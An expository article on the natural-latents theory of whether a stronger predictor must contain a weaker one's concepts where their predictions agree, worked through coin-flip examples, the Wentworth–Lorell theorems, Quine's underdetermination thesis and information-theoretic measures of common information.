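# Must a much stronger predictor share concepts with a weaker one where their predictions agree?

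## The question, with two coin predictors as an example

Two predictors can give the same probabilities for the same events and still work differently inside. A predictor here is anything that assigns probabilities to observations, such as a person, a statistical model, a neural network, or a scientific theory. The quantities it predicts are its observables. Most predictors also use quantities that nobody observes directly, such as a chess player's skill in a model of game results. Statisticians call these latent variables, or latents, and a latent that a predictor uses as a unit is roughly what people ordinarily call a concept. Suppose two predictors do equally well on some part of the world, but one is far more capable overall. The question is whether the weaker predictor's concepts for the shared part must be present, in some recoverable form, inside the stronger one.

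### Two predictors of one coin

Suppose someone flips a coin many times. The first predictor assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias θ, which is its probability of landing heads, and that the flips are independent given θ. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. It updates by Bayes' rule after each flip, and its probability of heads on the next flip is the average of θ under its current distribution over θ.

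The second predictor uses an urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya, and it has no θ. The urn starts with one ball for heads and one for tails, and each flip adds a ball of the kind that came up. The predictor stores only the number of balls of each kind. After *n* flips with *h* heads, the urn holds *h* + 1 heads balls out of *n* + 2, so the predictor gives heads the probability (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

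Suppose the coin lands heads, heads, tails. The two predictors then go through these steps:

| Flips so far | Balls in the urn (heads, tails) | Urn's probability of heads next | Density over the bias θ | Average of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| H | 2, 1 | 2/3 | 2θ | 2/3 |
| HH | 3, 1 | 3/4 | 3θ² | 3/4 |
| HHT | 3, 2 | 3/5 | 12θ²(1 − θ) | 3/5 |

The urn gives the whole sequence the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The bias predictor integrates θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1 and gets 1/3 − 1/4, which is also 1/12. The order of the flips doesn't change the probability under either predictor. For heads, tails, heads, the urn's product is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, again 1/12. Three heads in a row have probability 1/4 under both.

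Both predictors assign probability *h*!(*n* − *h*)!/(*n* + 1)! to each sequence of *n* flips with *h* heads. Their predictions therefore match for sequences of any length, and no run of flips could count as evidence for one predictor over the other. When the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every possible number of heads is equally likely, so after three flips 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads each have probability 1/4. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (Fernández and Fernández, 2021) derives the general result, in which a different starting mix of balls corresponds to a different prior over the bias.

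### Measuring what one variable tells about another

To measure how much of one predictor's latent another predictor holds, we need a unit of uncertainty. Shannon (1948) supplied one, the bit, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The entropy of a variable in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over its possible values, where *p* is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits.

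Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty left in one variable once another is known. In the coin example, the second flip on its own has an entropy of 1 bit. After the first flip, both predictors assign a probability of 2/3 to a repeat, so the entropy of the second flip falls to 0.92 bits. This 0.08-bit drop is the mutual information between the two flips. Shannon showed that knowing one variable never raises the average uncertainty about another, so mutual information is never negative.

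KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average number of bits by which one distribution's predictions fall short when another distribution is true. If a coin lands heads three times in four and a predictor always assigns heads a probability of one half, the divergence is 0.19 bits per flip. If the coin is fair and the predictor assigns heads three quarters, the divergence is 0.21 bits per flip, so the order of comparison matters. Between the urn and the bias predictor, the divergence is zero over any number of flips, which is what exact agreement on observables means.

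A mapping is a rule that gives the value of one predictor's latent from the value of the other's. For latents with a finite number of possible values, an exact mapping exists when the conditional entropy of the first latent given the second is zero. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) treats a small conditional entropy as an approximate mapping, which lets us describe concepts that two predictors almost share.

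### What each coin predictor could recover from the other

The two predictors make identical predictions, but at any finite time neither θ nor the urn's counts can be worked out exactly from the other. A coin with θ = 0.7 gives exactly seven heads in ten flips only about 27% of the time, so θ doesn't determine the counts. The counts don't determine θ either. After 70 heads in 100 flips, θ still has a standard deviation of about 0.045, and after 7,000 heads in 10,000 flips it has one of about 0.005. One flip gives 0.28 bits of information about θ and a hundred flips give about 2.7. After that, each fourfold increase in the number of flips adds roughly one more bit. The exact value of θ would take infinitely many bits to write down, so no finite number of flips is enough to determine it.

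Whether this makes the answer no depends on what one takes the latent to be. The bias predictor has a variable, θ, and a belief about that variable, which is the density in the table. The density after *n* flips is proportional to θ^*h* (1 − θ)^(*n* − *h*). One can compute the density from the two counts and recover both counts from the density. The belief about the bias therefore contains the same information as the contents of the urn, although neither predictor has the bias itself.

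The bias is also implicit in the urn, in a sense. If the urn keeps generating flips from its own probabilities, the fraction of heads converges with probability one to a limit. Across runs, this limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Given its value, the flips are independent and each lands heads with that probability. The limit therefore has the same role as θ in the first predictor's model.

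This is an instance of a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) gives the general version. If a predictor treats the order of an endless series of observations as irrelevant, its predictions correspond to exactly one prior over such a limit. A parameter like θ is then a summary of the whole infinite sequence, and uncertainty about it is uncertainty about observations not yet made. De Finetti regarded parameters only as a tool for getting from past observations to future ones. On his view, the urn predictor has no register labelled "bias", but its predictions imply every testable claim that the bias predictor makes using one.

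The theorem supports the idea that predictors with equal predictions share concepts, but it depends heavily on symmetry and an infinite series of flips, and it covers only latents that affect the flips. Suppose we add a second latent to the bias predictor, the weekday on which the mint struck the coin, and model it as having no influence on how the coin lands. The predictions don't change. The weekday has an entropy of 2.8 bits, and neither the urn's counts nor any other record of the flips contains any of them. So agreement on observables cannot guarantee a mapping for every latent in a predictor, and any guarantee must include a condition on which latents qualify.

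### Quine's thesis and the evidence of shared concepts

Philosophers of science have faced the same problem with whole theories. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) considered the thesis that our theory of the world has rivals with all the same observable consequences but incompatible claims about everything else. Some such rivals are easy to construct. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory produces a text that contradicts the original, but as Quine pointed out, an ordinary reader would say that the two express one theory in different words. He therefore restricted the thesis to rivals that no redefinition of terms could turn into each other. He wrote that it was "an open question" whether such rivals always exist.

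Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, answered this question for theories that are consistent, have axioms that a computer program could list, and posit infinitely many unobservable objects. Numbers count as unobservable objects, so a standard formal version of general relativity qualifies. He renames the theory's unobservable objects and adds the claim that nothing fits the old name. He then adds a separate set of numbers and the claim that none of them encodes a proof of a contradiction in the rest of the theory. The enlarged theory has the same observable consequences as the original, but by a corollary of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the original cannot reproduce it, however the original's vocabulary is reinterpreted.

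One could delete the arithmetic added in this proof, like the weekday in the coin example, with no loss of empirical content. Johannesson grants this, although he also describes a way to make the theory's other claims conditional on the arithmetic so that it no longer looks superfluous. More importantly for shared concepts, the enlarged theory can still interpret the original, even though the original cannot interpret the enlarged one. Johannesson compares this to the familiar case of set theory, which can interpret arithmetic because one can build the numbers out of sets, while arithmetic cannot interpret set theory. If we treat the richer theory as the stronger predictor, his rival theories are cases where the weaker theory's concepts survive inside the stronger one. They refute equivalence but leave open whether the weaker theory's concepts must always survive.

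Concepts do seem to be shared in everyday life, which counts against Quine's thesis. Wentworth and Lorell note that language works at all. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to pick out its meaning from all conceivable ones, so they must already have most of the candidate concepts. Researchers also find what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and there is evidence that separately trained networks develop similar internal representations. These are good reasons to expect considerable overlap in practice, but they are weaker evidence about predictors in general. People have similar brains and surroundings, and many of the networks learned from text and pictures that people made. These common origins could explain the overlap, whether or not equal predictions lead to shared concepts.

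### Why the answer matters

Communication between unlike minds depends on shared concepts. If two people from different cultures, or a person and an AI system, can predict the same events but have no concepts in common, a word that one uses may not correspond to any concept the other has. The online essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the point to values. People cared about their friends and about trees long before anyone knew that both consist of quantum fields, so a system that is to act on those values needs some counterpart of the concepts in which people hold them. The question also matters in science. Newtonian gravity reappears within general relativity as an approximation, and a scientist choosing concepts today would like to know which of them a future theory will have to keep. Wentworth and Lorell hope that a mathematical guarantee could let scientists check that choice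 in advance.

### Readings of the question

"Must" implies a guarantee, which covers every predictor that meets its conditions, however strange, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. A tendency concerns only the predictors that actually arise through evolution, schooling or training, and it can be strong even where no guarantee holds. Wentworth and Lorell consider the tendency fairly well supported and try to find the guarantee. That requires a different kind of evidence, because measuring a thousand trained networks can reveal a lot about how such networks tend to behave but can't guarantee that the next design will behave the same way.

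Two predictors can also agree only approximately. If the urn starts with two balls of each kind instead of one, its first prediction is still 1/2, but after one head it gives 3/5 where the bias predictor gives 2/3. It assigns heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/12. The divergence over the first two flips is only about 0.014 bits, and after 70 heads in 100 flips, the urn gives the next flip a 0.692 probability of heads and the bias predictor gives 0.696. Outside textbooks, any two predictors will agree approximately at best. A result for exact agreement may not hold for approximate agreement, and predictors that differ only slightly in their predictions may still differ greatly internally.

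A mapping between two predictors' concepts can run in only one direction. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same series with a large, messy neural network. Under certain conditions, which make the die's bias a "natural latent", any internal activity of the network that accounts for the link between earlier and later rolls must encode the bias. That activity may also encode much more, in which case Alice could find her concept in Bob's network but could not derive the rest from her own model. A mapping can also run only from Alice's model to Bob's network. For example, part of the network might track only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up, which Alice can compute from the full bias, but the full bias can't be recovered from it. A weaker predictor that wants to locate its own concepts in a stronger one needs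 only a mapping from the stronger to the weaker, which is a much weaker requirement than equivalence, where each latent determines the other.

Finally, a mapping may exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a third coin predictor stores its record as the single number 2^*h* × 3^*t*, where *t* is the number of tails. After seven heads and three tails, it stores 3,456. The number doesn't look like a record of coin flips, but it has only one prime factorization, so anyone who thinks to factor it can recover both counts. In a network with billions of internal numbers and no hint about the code, the search could be very hard. Wentworth and Lorell guarantee only that translation is possible in principle, and the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

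## When equal predictions guarantee a mapping between concepts

A latent that has no bearing on the observables, such as the weekday on which the mint struck the coin, may not be recoverable from another predictor that makes the same predictions. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved that a latent meeting a certain condition is recoverable from any other predictor that makes the same predictions and fully explains them. They also proved that no weaker condition is enough without further assumptions about the other predictor.

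### Alice, Bob and their shared predictions

The theorems concern two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They divide part of it into two observables, X1 and X2, such as two batches of coin flips or two regions of a gas. Their predictions for X1 and X2 must match exactly, but they can disagree about everything else. The theorems would still apply to the coin flips if, for example, Bob were far better than Alice at chemistry.

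Each agent explains the relationship between X1 and X2 with a latent. Wentworth and Lorell require this explanation to be complete. They call this condition mediation, and it means that X1 and X2 are independent given the latent, so P(X1, X2 | latent) = P(X1 | latent) × P(X2 | latent). If an agent has several latents, they count together as one.

Many predictors meet this condition automatically. Suppose Bob looks at X1, keeps a record of it, and predicts X2 from the record alone. X1 can then affect his prediction only through the record, so the record mediates. The contents of Pólya's urn after a first batch of flips are such a record, and so is everything a neural network carries forward from the first half of a text to the second. Mediation is a condition on Bob's model, not on the world, so the theorems still apply to Alice's and Bob's latents if both are wrong about a gas in exactly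 the same way.

The latent that Alice hopes to find in Bob's model must also be redundant, meaning that X1 alone determines its value and X2 alone does too. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the observables are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle and the latent is the bicycle's colour, which anyone can tell from a single patch. A natural latent is one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

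Three fair coins, S, U and V, give an exact example. X1 consists of S and U, and X2 consists of S and V, so the observables share one bit and each has a private bit. S is a natural latent because it can be determined from either observable and the private bits are independent of each other. The pair (S, U) also mediates, but it isn't redundant because X2 contains no information about U. A latent with only one possible value is trivially redundant, but it doesn't mediate because it doesn't account for the bit that X1 and X2 share.

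### A mediator determines every redundant latent

Let M be any latent that mediates between X1 and X2, and let R be any redundant latent. The central theorem is that M determines R, even if the two latents come from different agents.

Suppose M did not determine R. Then for some value of M, R could still take two different values, say red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1. The observables are independent given M, so X1 would indicate red and X2 blue with probability 0.09. But X1 and X2 can never indicate different values of a redundant latent, so M must determine R. Wentworth used this argument in *A Correspondence Theorem* (2020), a forerunner of the 2025 results.

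The approximate version needs a measure of how badly each condition fails. Write H(R | X1) for the conditional entropy of R given X1, and I(X1; X2 | M) for the mutual information that remains between X1 and X2 given M. The redundancy error ε_red is the larger of H(R | X1) and H(R | X2). The mediation error ε_med is I(X1; X2 | M), which equals the KL divergence between the model's real distribution and one in which M mediates perfectly. The theorem then becomes

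H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but three standard facts about entropy give the same bound:

1. H(R | M) = I(R; X1 | M) + H(R | M, X1). The uncertainty about R splits into a part that X1 would remove and a part that would remain. The remaining part is at most H(R | X1), and so at most ε_red, because extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty.
2. I(R; X1 | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + I(R; X1 | M, X2). The right-hand side is what X1 tells about R and X2 together, which can't be less than what it tells about R alone.
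3. I(R; X1 | M, X2) ≤ H(R | X2) ≤ ε_red. X1 can't remove more uncertainty about R than X2 has left.

The total error is one mediation error plus two redundancy errors. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives a short diagram proof, in which M is the only connection between X1 and X2. The proof attaches one copy of R to X1 and another to X2, each adding an error of at most ε_red. It then drops X1 and X2, leaving two identical copies of R connected only through M. Two identical copies can be independent given M only if M determines them.

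The theorem requires Alice's latent to satisfy redundancy and Bob's to satisfy mediation. So if Alice is the weaker predictor, her concept doesn't have to explain everything that connects X1 and X2. She only has to be able to read it from either one.

### Smallest, largest and unique

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Since it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every redundant latent, because it mediates, and is therefore the largest redundant latent. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observables, each latent determines the other. In the approximate case, the entropy of each latent given the other is small, within the same kind of bound.

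In the three-coin example, Bob could use S, S and the weekday, or the whole of X1, and Alice could recover S from any of them. He could also encode S in two bits, a random bit T and a bit W that is 0 if T matches S and 1 if it doesn't. Neither bit carries any information about S on its own, but together they determine it. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice's concept can be recovered from Bob's latents as a whole, but the concept may not correspond to any single latent.

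Conversely, Alice can't get this guarantee without redundancy. Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, because knowing X1 leaves nothing more to learn about it, so X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1. His model is then just a copy of X1 and a table of the probabilities of X2 for each value of X1, but it predicts as well as Alice's. A latent that is recoverable from every mediator must therefore be recoverable from X1, and by the same reasoning from X2, which is the definition of redundancy. If Alice wants recovery only to within ε bits, the entropy of her latent must be at most ε given X1 alone and at most ε given X2 alone. The pair (S, U) fails this test, because Bob would have no information about U if he used X2 as his latent.

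The converse yields a natural latent only if Alice's latent is a mediator. Recoverability alone isn't enough, because a constant can be recovered from every model without explaining anything.

Wentworth's *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives an earlier version of the converse, in which two agents study a spreadsheet with many columns. Bob's latent is all the columns but one, so Alice's latent must be readable from any set of columns that leaves out only one. This is a weaker requirement than being readable from each column alone. The essay also mentions that small differences between the agents' predictions can sometimes make the theorems fail badly.

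The converse lets Bob use any mediator, even a raw copy of X1, and one could reasonably object that no capable predictor would use such a copy as a concept. Wentworth and Lorell claim necessity only "absent further constraints". If Bob has limited memory, for example, more of Alice's latents might be recoverable from his model than the theorem covers. Showing this would require a new theorem that includes the memory constraint.

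### The pattern behind exact cases

Few pairs of observables have an exact natural latent. The three coins do, and the reason is visible in their joint probabilities. In this table, the first digit of each observable is the shared bit S and the second is its private bit:

| | X2 = 00 | X2 = 01 | X2 = 10 | X2 = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
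| X1 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

All the probability lies in two blocks, and the natural latent is the label of the block. Every exact case has this form. Suppose f1 reads the latent from X1 and f2 reads it from X2. Redundancy means a pair of values has probability zero unless f1(X1) = f2(X2), so the table splits into one block for each value of the latent. Mediation means X1 and X2 are independent within a block. Conversely, if a table has this form, the block label can be read from either observable and accounts for all the dependence between them. Wentworth derived this pattern in 2020 under a looser definition that let the mapping from Bob's latent include random noise, and found that allowing noise did not change the result.

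A table with no zeros forms a single block. Take the first two flips of the coin from the earlier example. Two heads have probability 1/3, two tails have 1/3, and the two mixed results have 1/6 each. The only latent that can be determined exactly from either flip alone is a constant, which can't account for the 0.08 bits that the flips share. Wentworth and Lorell say there is no good approximate natural latent either, because two flips are too few to identify the bias. Noise would also eliminate the exact natural latent in the three-coin example. If the two observables' copies of S differed once in a hundred trials, every cell in the table would be positive.

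A redundant latent is often easier to find than a natural one. If a quantity computed from X1 always equals a quantity computed from X2, it can be recovered from any mediator, even if the rest of the table has no clear structure. In Wentworth's example, physicists calculate the gravitational constant from two sets of measurements. To the extent that the two values must match, any future theory that accounts for both sets must contain something corresponding to the constant. Most equations of physics are constraints of this kind, so this result could cover much of what physicists would want a new theory to preserve.

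Early versions of the theory also allowed "stochastic" natural latents, which can include randomness, such as the block label together with an unrelated die roll. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that an exact stochastic latent exists only if the table has blocks, in which case the block label is a deterministic latent. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof for the approximate case in 2025, but one of its steps was invalid. In August 2026 Lorell published a replacement, produced with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs. It shows that a deterministic natural latent exists with at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's total error. Later work cut the factor to 96, but even then a stochastic latent with an error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic one with an error of up to 0.96 bits.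 Numerical tests suggest the true factor is close to 2.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case with numbers. Carol has a uniform prior over the unknown bias of a coin. She flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each batch. Each flip counts as 0 or 1, so the median is the side that came up more often. X1 is the first batch, X2 is the second, the mediator M is the bias, and R is the median of the first batch.

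The mediation error is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. The error for the first batch is also zero because that batch determines its own median. The third error is positive because the second batch determines the first batch's median only approximately. The two batches have different medians about 1.8% of the time, almost always because the bias is close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell computed the remaining entropy over all 1,001 × 1,001 combinations of head counts and got 0.058 bits. As a rough check, they note that a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction. Biases within 0.03 of one half make up 6% of the prior and leave roughly 1 bit of doubt about the median. Other biases leave almost none, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

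With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem bounds the entropy of the median given the bias at about 0.12 bits. This is looser than necessary because the theorem counts the redundancy error twice, although only the second batch has one. Counting each error separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits. Someone who knew the exact bias and guessed the median from it would be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

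The urn from the earlier example is another possible Bob. After the first batch, its contents mediate between the batches and determine the first median exactly. After both batches, the urn records only the total number of heads, which isn't a mediator because, given the total, the number of heads in one batch determines the number in the other. If the total is 1,000 and the first batch had 480 heads, the second must have had 520. On average, about 5 bits of dependence remain between the batches given the total, so the theorem's bound is useless. But the total determines the first median to within about 0.03 bits. A good mapping may therefore exist even when mediation fails and the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

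How the flips are grouped also affects the result. A single flip gives little evidence about the bias, while a batch of 1,000 shows which way the coin is biased almost every time. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about 1,000 rolls of a die. Their error term grows with the number of observables, so treating every roll as a separate observable gives a poor bound, and treating the rolls as two groups of 500 gives a much better one.

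### Temperature

Gas temperature is a more familiar concept, and it comes close to being a natural latent. Suppose X1 and X2 are the positions and velocities of all the particles in two small regions, some distance apart, of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, a cube of helium a tenth of a millimetre across contains about 25 trillion atoms, enough for their speeds to determine the temperature to within about 0.00005 degrees. Either region is therefore enough to estimate the temperature, which gives approximate redundancy. Collisions quickly scramble everything else about the particles, so regions that aren't too close together are nearly independent given the temperature, which gives approximate mediation.

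Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature, and his latent is the trajectory of every particle between the two regions. If these trajectories explain why the regions are related, they must approximately determine the temperature. Bob may know vastly more about the gas than Alice, but he can't account for the relationship without the information in her concept. The theorem also applies to coarser concepts, such as whether the gas is above 50°C. This can be read from either region, so any mediator approximately determines it too, except when the temperature is very close to 50°C.

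In the temperature example, two regions give the same temperature to several decimal places but not to twenty, so the temperature is redundant only to some finite precision. The total heads count is a very precise summary of both batches, and its extra precision stops it from being a mediator.

Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in any system that conserves part of its state over time and loses the rest. The conserved part can be determined from either the initial state or a much later one, and the two states are nearly independent given it. Physics therefore provides especially favourable examples, such as the energy of an isolated gas. Concepts like "window" or "friend" don't correspond to conserved quantities, and nobody has calculated redundancy and mediation errors for them.

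### From the natural abstraction hypothesis to the 2025 theorems

The theory began with the correspondence principle from physics, which requires a new theory to reproduce an old one wherever the old one works. Wentworth wanted a theorem stating when he could expect this of his own models. He also applied the idea to everyday objects. For example, any model that predicts the world around him well enough should have some structure that corresponds to his notion of a flower. The 2020 theorem was a limited start because it required the exact distribution of the observables, and he assumed without proof that an approximate version would hold.

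In 2021, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* set out a broader conjecture made up of three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information relevant far away. The second, human-compatibility, is that people use these summaries as their everyday concepts. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries. The essay treats the first two claims as empirical and the third as mathematical. The 2025 theorems mainly concern convergence, and they cover only part of it, because a mind doesn't necessarily use a latent that can be recovered from it.

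Two reviews in 2023 criticized Wentworth's mathematics. The more detailed one was by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, three AI safety researchers. The other was by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shared Wentworth's aims and had tried at length to get a usable theorem from him. Both objected to the role of infinity. The main results at the time were about information that survives along an endless chain of variables, or through endless rounds of redrawing each variable from the others. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Soares complained that the theorem he examined was no use for reasoning about windows, because there are finitely many of them. Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right goal and later said they had been harder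 than he expected.

The 2025 theorems address this objection. They require only two finite observables, with every error expressed in bits, as in the coin example. Complete proofs also replace some of the sketches that Chan, Lang and Jenner criticized as too informal.

The reviewers' objection about the choice of variables is still open. They described two particles that are always on the same side of some point, either left or right. Either particle's position is enough to determine the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles, and the distance vector contains no information about the side. Similarly, if one divides the three coins into S and (U, V), the two observables are independent and the only natural latent is a constant. Wentworth replied that physical locality strongly favours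 some divisions over others. The reviewers doubted that this would rule out descriptions as ordinary as a centre of mass. The 2025 theorems assume that Alice and Bob agree on a division, which seems mild for two people watching the same gas but is a substantial assumption for very different minds.

The theorems also don't address how much computation translation takes. It took little for the coin predictor that stored its counts as powers of 2 and 3. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the much harder case of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input.

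Soares's other main objection was that one of the theorems assumed what most needed explaining, that the world so often permits small summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner likewise found no theorem behind the claim that such summaries are small, and Wentworth conceded that he had overstated the case by calling it basically proven. The 2025 results give the exact conditions under which a natural latent exists for a given pair of observables, but they don't show that such pairs are common. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that minds will use these latents. They argue that a predictor that can pass little information from one observation to the next has a reason to keep the smallest mediator, and that one that must work even if it loses any single input has a reason to track what is redundant.

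Soares suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a very large number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it used. The theorems don't rule this out, because a natural latent is unique only for a particular choice of two parts of the world, X1 and X2, and there are countless such choices.

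## How noise limits any concept two observers can share

A little noise in the observables is enough to eliminate an exact natural latent, as in the three-coin example. Real observations nearly always carry some noise, so the practical question is how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be. Alice's and Bob's predictions still match exactly here, and the noise is part of what they both predict. If Alice sees only X1 and Bob sees only X2, a redundant latent is one that each can work out from what they see.

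### Two definitions of common information

In the 1970s, information theorists came up with two different measures of what a pair of variables has in common.

In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner defined the common information, K, as the entropy of the most informative quantity that two observers can each compute with certainty, one from X1 alone and the other from X2 alone. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two traffic-monitoring systems at one intersection. One labels an object "car" where the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The finest labelling on which they always agree is light vehicle, heavy vehicle or person, and K is the entropy of that labelling. When a table of joint probabilities splits into blocks, K is the entropy of the block label.

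Aaron Wyner asked in 1975 how much information a latent must carry to explain the dependence between X1 and X2 completely. His common information, C, is the smallest value of I(X1, X2; W) over all latents W that mediate between X1 and X2. For example, when two microphones record one speaker, the voice mediates between the recordings, because once it is known, neither recording gives any more information about the other. But neither recording determines the voice exactly, because each has its own background noise. *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation* (Tan, 2021) describes a practical meaning of C that Wyner proved. One machine must produce X1 and another must produce X2. They can't communicate, but both receive the same stream of random bits. C is the number of shared bits per pair that they need for their outputs to have the right joint distribution.

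Mutual information, I, lies between the two measures:

K ≤ I ≤ C.

If both sides can compute a quantity, X1 gives at least as much information about X2 as that quantity's entropy, so K can't exceed I. If W mediates, all the information X1 gives about X2 goes through W, so W must carry at least I bits and C can't be less than I. An exact natural latent has entropy at most K, because each side can compute it, and at least C, because it mediates. It can therefore exist only if K, I and C are all equal. Karakasis and Saad also show the converse, that when the three are equal, the quantity behind K explains all the dependence.

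As more observers join, K never rises and C never falls, so the gap between them can grow. Suppose three people look at three fair coins U, V and T, and each person sees only two of them: U and V, V and T, or T and U. Any two people have one coin in common, which is an exact natural latent for their two views, so K and C are both 1 bit. No coin is visible to all three people, so K for the whole group is 0. Explaining all the dependence among them takes all three coins, so C is 3 bits.

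### One noisy bit

Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it, except that a random bit replaces the copy in a small share of cases. The random bit matches X1 half the time, so 1% noise makes the two bits differ in 0.5% of cases.

| Noise | How often the bits differ | K | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 20% | 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

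With 1% noise, all four combinations of X1 and X2 can occur. The only thing Alice and Bob can then be certain to agree on is a constant, so K drops from 1 bit to 0, while the mutual information hardly changes.

Wyner also found that the simplest complete explanation for such a pair is a hidden fair bit that each observer reads with an independent chance of error. If each reading is wrong about 5.3% of the time, the two readings differ 10% of the time, as in the last row. The hidden bit carries 0.873 bits of information about the two readings together, although the readings share only 0.531 bits with each other. The hidden bit can't be computed from the two readings, since both can be wrong at once.

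K is 0 for the noisy bit even if Alice and Bob collect many noisy pairs. Wyner's statement of K, which Tan reproduces, lets both sides process long runs of independent pairs and requires only that their chance of disagreeing shrink to zero as the runs get longer. Hans Witsenhausen explained in 1975 why K is still 0, using the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. Under mild conditions, K is above zero only if the maximal correlation is 1. For bits that differ 10% of the time it is 0.8, and longer runs don't raise it. So if Alice and Bob each reduce their runs to a single fair bit, they will disagree at least 10% of the time however long the runs are, and they could achieve 10% using only the first pair.

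Repetition removes noise only when what the observers want to know stays the same. Longer batches of coin flips helped in the earlier example because every flip depended on the same bias. Here each pair contains a new hidden bit, so more pairs don't remove the noise.

### The sum rule

K shows whether exact agreement is possible. When it isn't, we need a second version of redundancy to find how large the errors must be.

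For a deterministic natural latent L, the redundancy error for Alice's view is H(L | X1), as in the previous section. A stochastic natural latent may also include randomness that neither view reveals. Its redundancy error for Alice's view is I(L; X2 | X1), the number of bits about L that X2 would add to what she already has. This is never larger than H(L | X1), so any lower limit on the stochastic errors also applies to the deterministic ones.

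Call the two stochastic redundancy errors e1 = I(L; X2 | X1) and e2 = I(L; X1 | X2), and the mediation error m = I(X1; X2 | L). What the two views together tell about L is what X2 tells plus what X1 adds:

I(L; X1, X2) = I(L; X2) + e2.

There are two ways to add up what L and X1 together tell about X2, depending on which comes first:

I(X1; X2) + e1 = I(L; X2) + m.

Solving the second equation for e1 and adding e2 from the first makes I(L; X2) cancel, which leaves

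e1 + e2 = I(L; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + m.

For every latent and every distribution, the redundancy errors add up to the information the latent carries about the observables, minus the mutual information between the observables, plus any dependence between them that the latent leaves unexplained. In the example with three fair coins S, U and V, where X1 is (S, U) and X2 is (S, V), the latent S carries 1 bit, the observables share 1 bit, and no dependence is left unexplained, so the total is 0. If the latent is instead the pair (S, U), it carries 2 bits and the total is 1, because Bob sees only X2 and so can't see U.

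If a latent explains all the dependence, m is 0 and the latent carries at least C bits, so the redundancy errors add up to at least C − I. For the noisy bit, this is a much smaller problem than the fall in K. With 1% noise, Wyner's hidden bit has a redundancy error of 0.02 bits for each view. When the bits differ 10% of the time, the error is 0.17 bits. So a yes-or-no fact can still be a nearly natural latent when there is a little noise, even though no exact natural latent exists.

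### Two readings with Gaussian noise

Many quantities vary continuously. Suppose X1 and X2 are readings from two thermometers, both following a bell curve, with correlation ρ between 0 and 1. The maximal correlation of a Gaussian pair is ρ itself, so K is 0 unless the readings are identical. The other two measures have simple formulas:

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) and C = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

Their difference, C − I, is log₂(1 + ρ). By the sum rule, the redundancy errors of a latent that explains all the dependence must add up to at least this much, so at least one view must have an error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ). A hidden temperature that both thermometers read with independent noise of equal size has exactly this minimum error for each view. The minimum rises with the correlation, from 0.46 bits at ρ = 0.9 to 0.496 bits at ρ = 0.99, and approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1.

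The half bit comes from averaging two readings. If the hidden temperature has variance 1 before any reading, its variance is 1 − ρ after one reading and (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) after both. When ρ is close to 1, the second reading nearly halves the variance, which adds about half a bit of information however small the variance already was.

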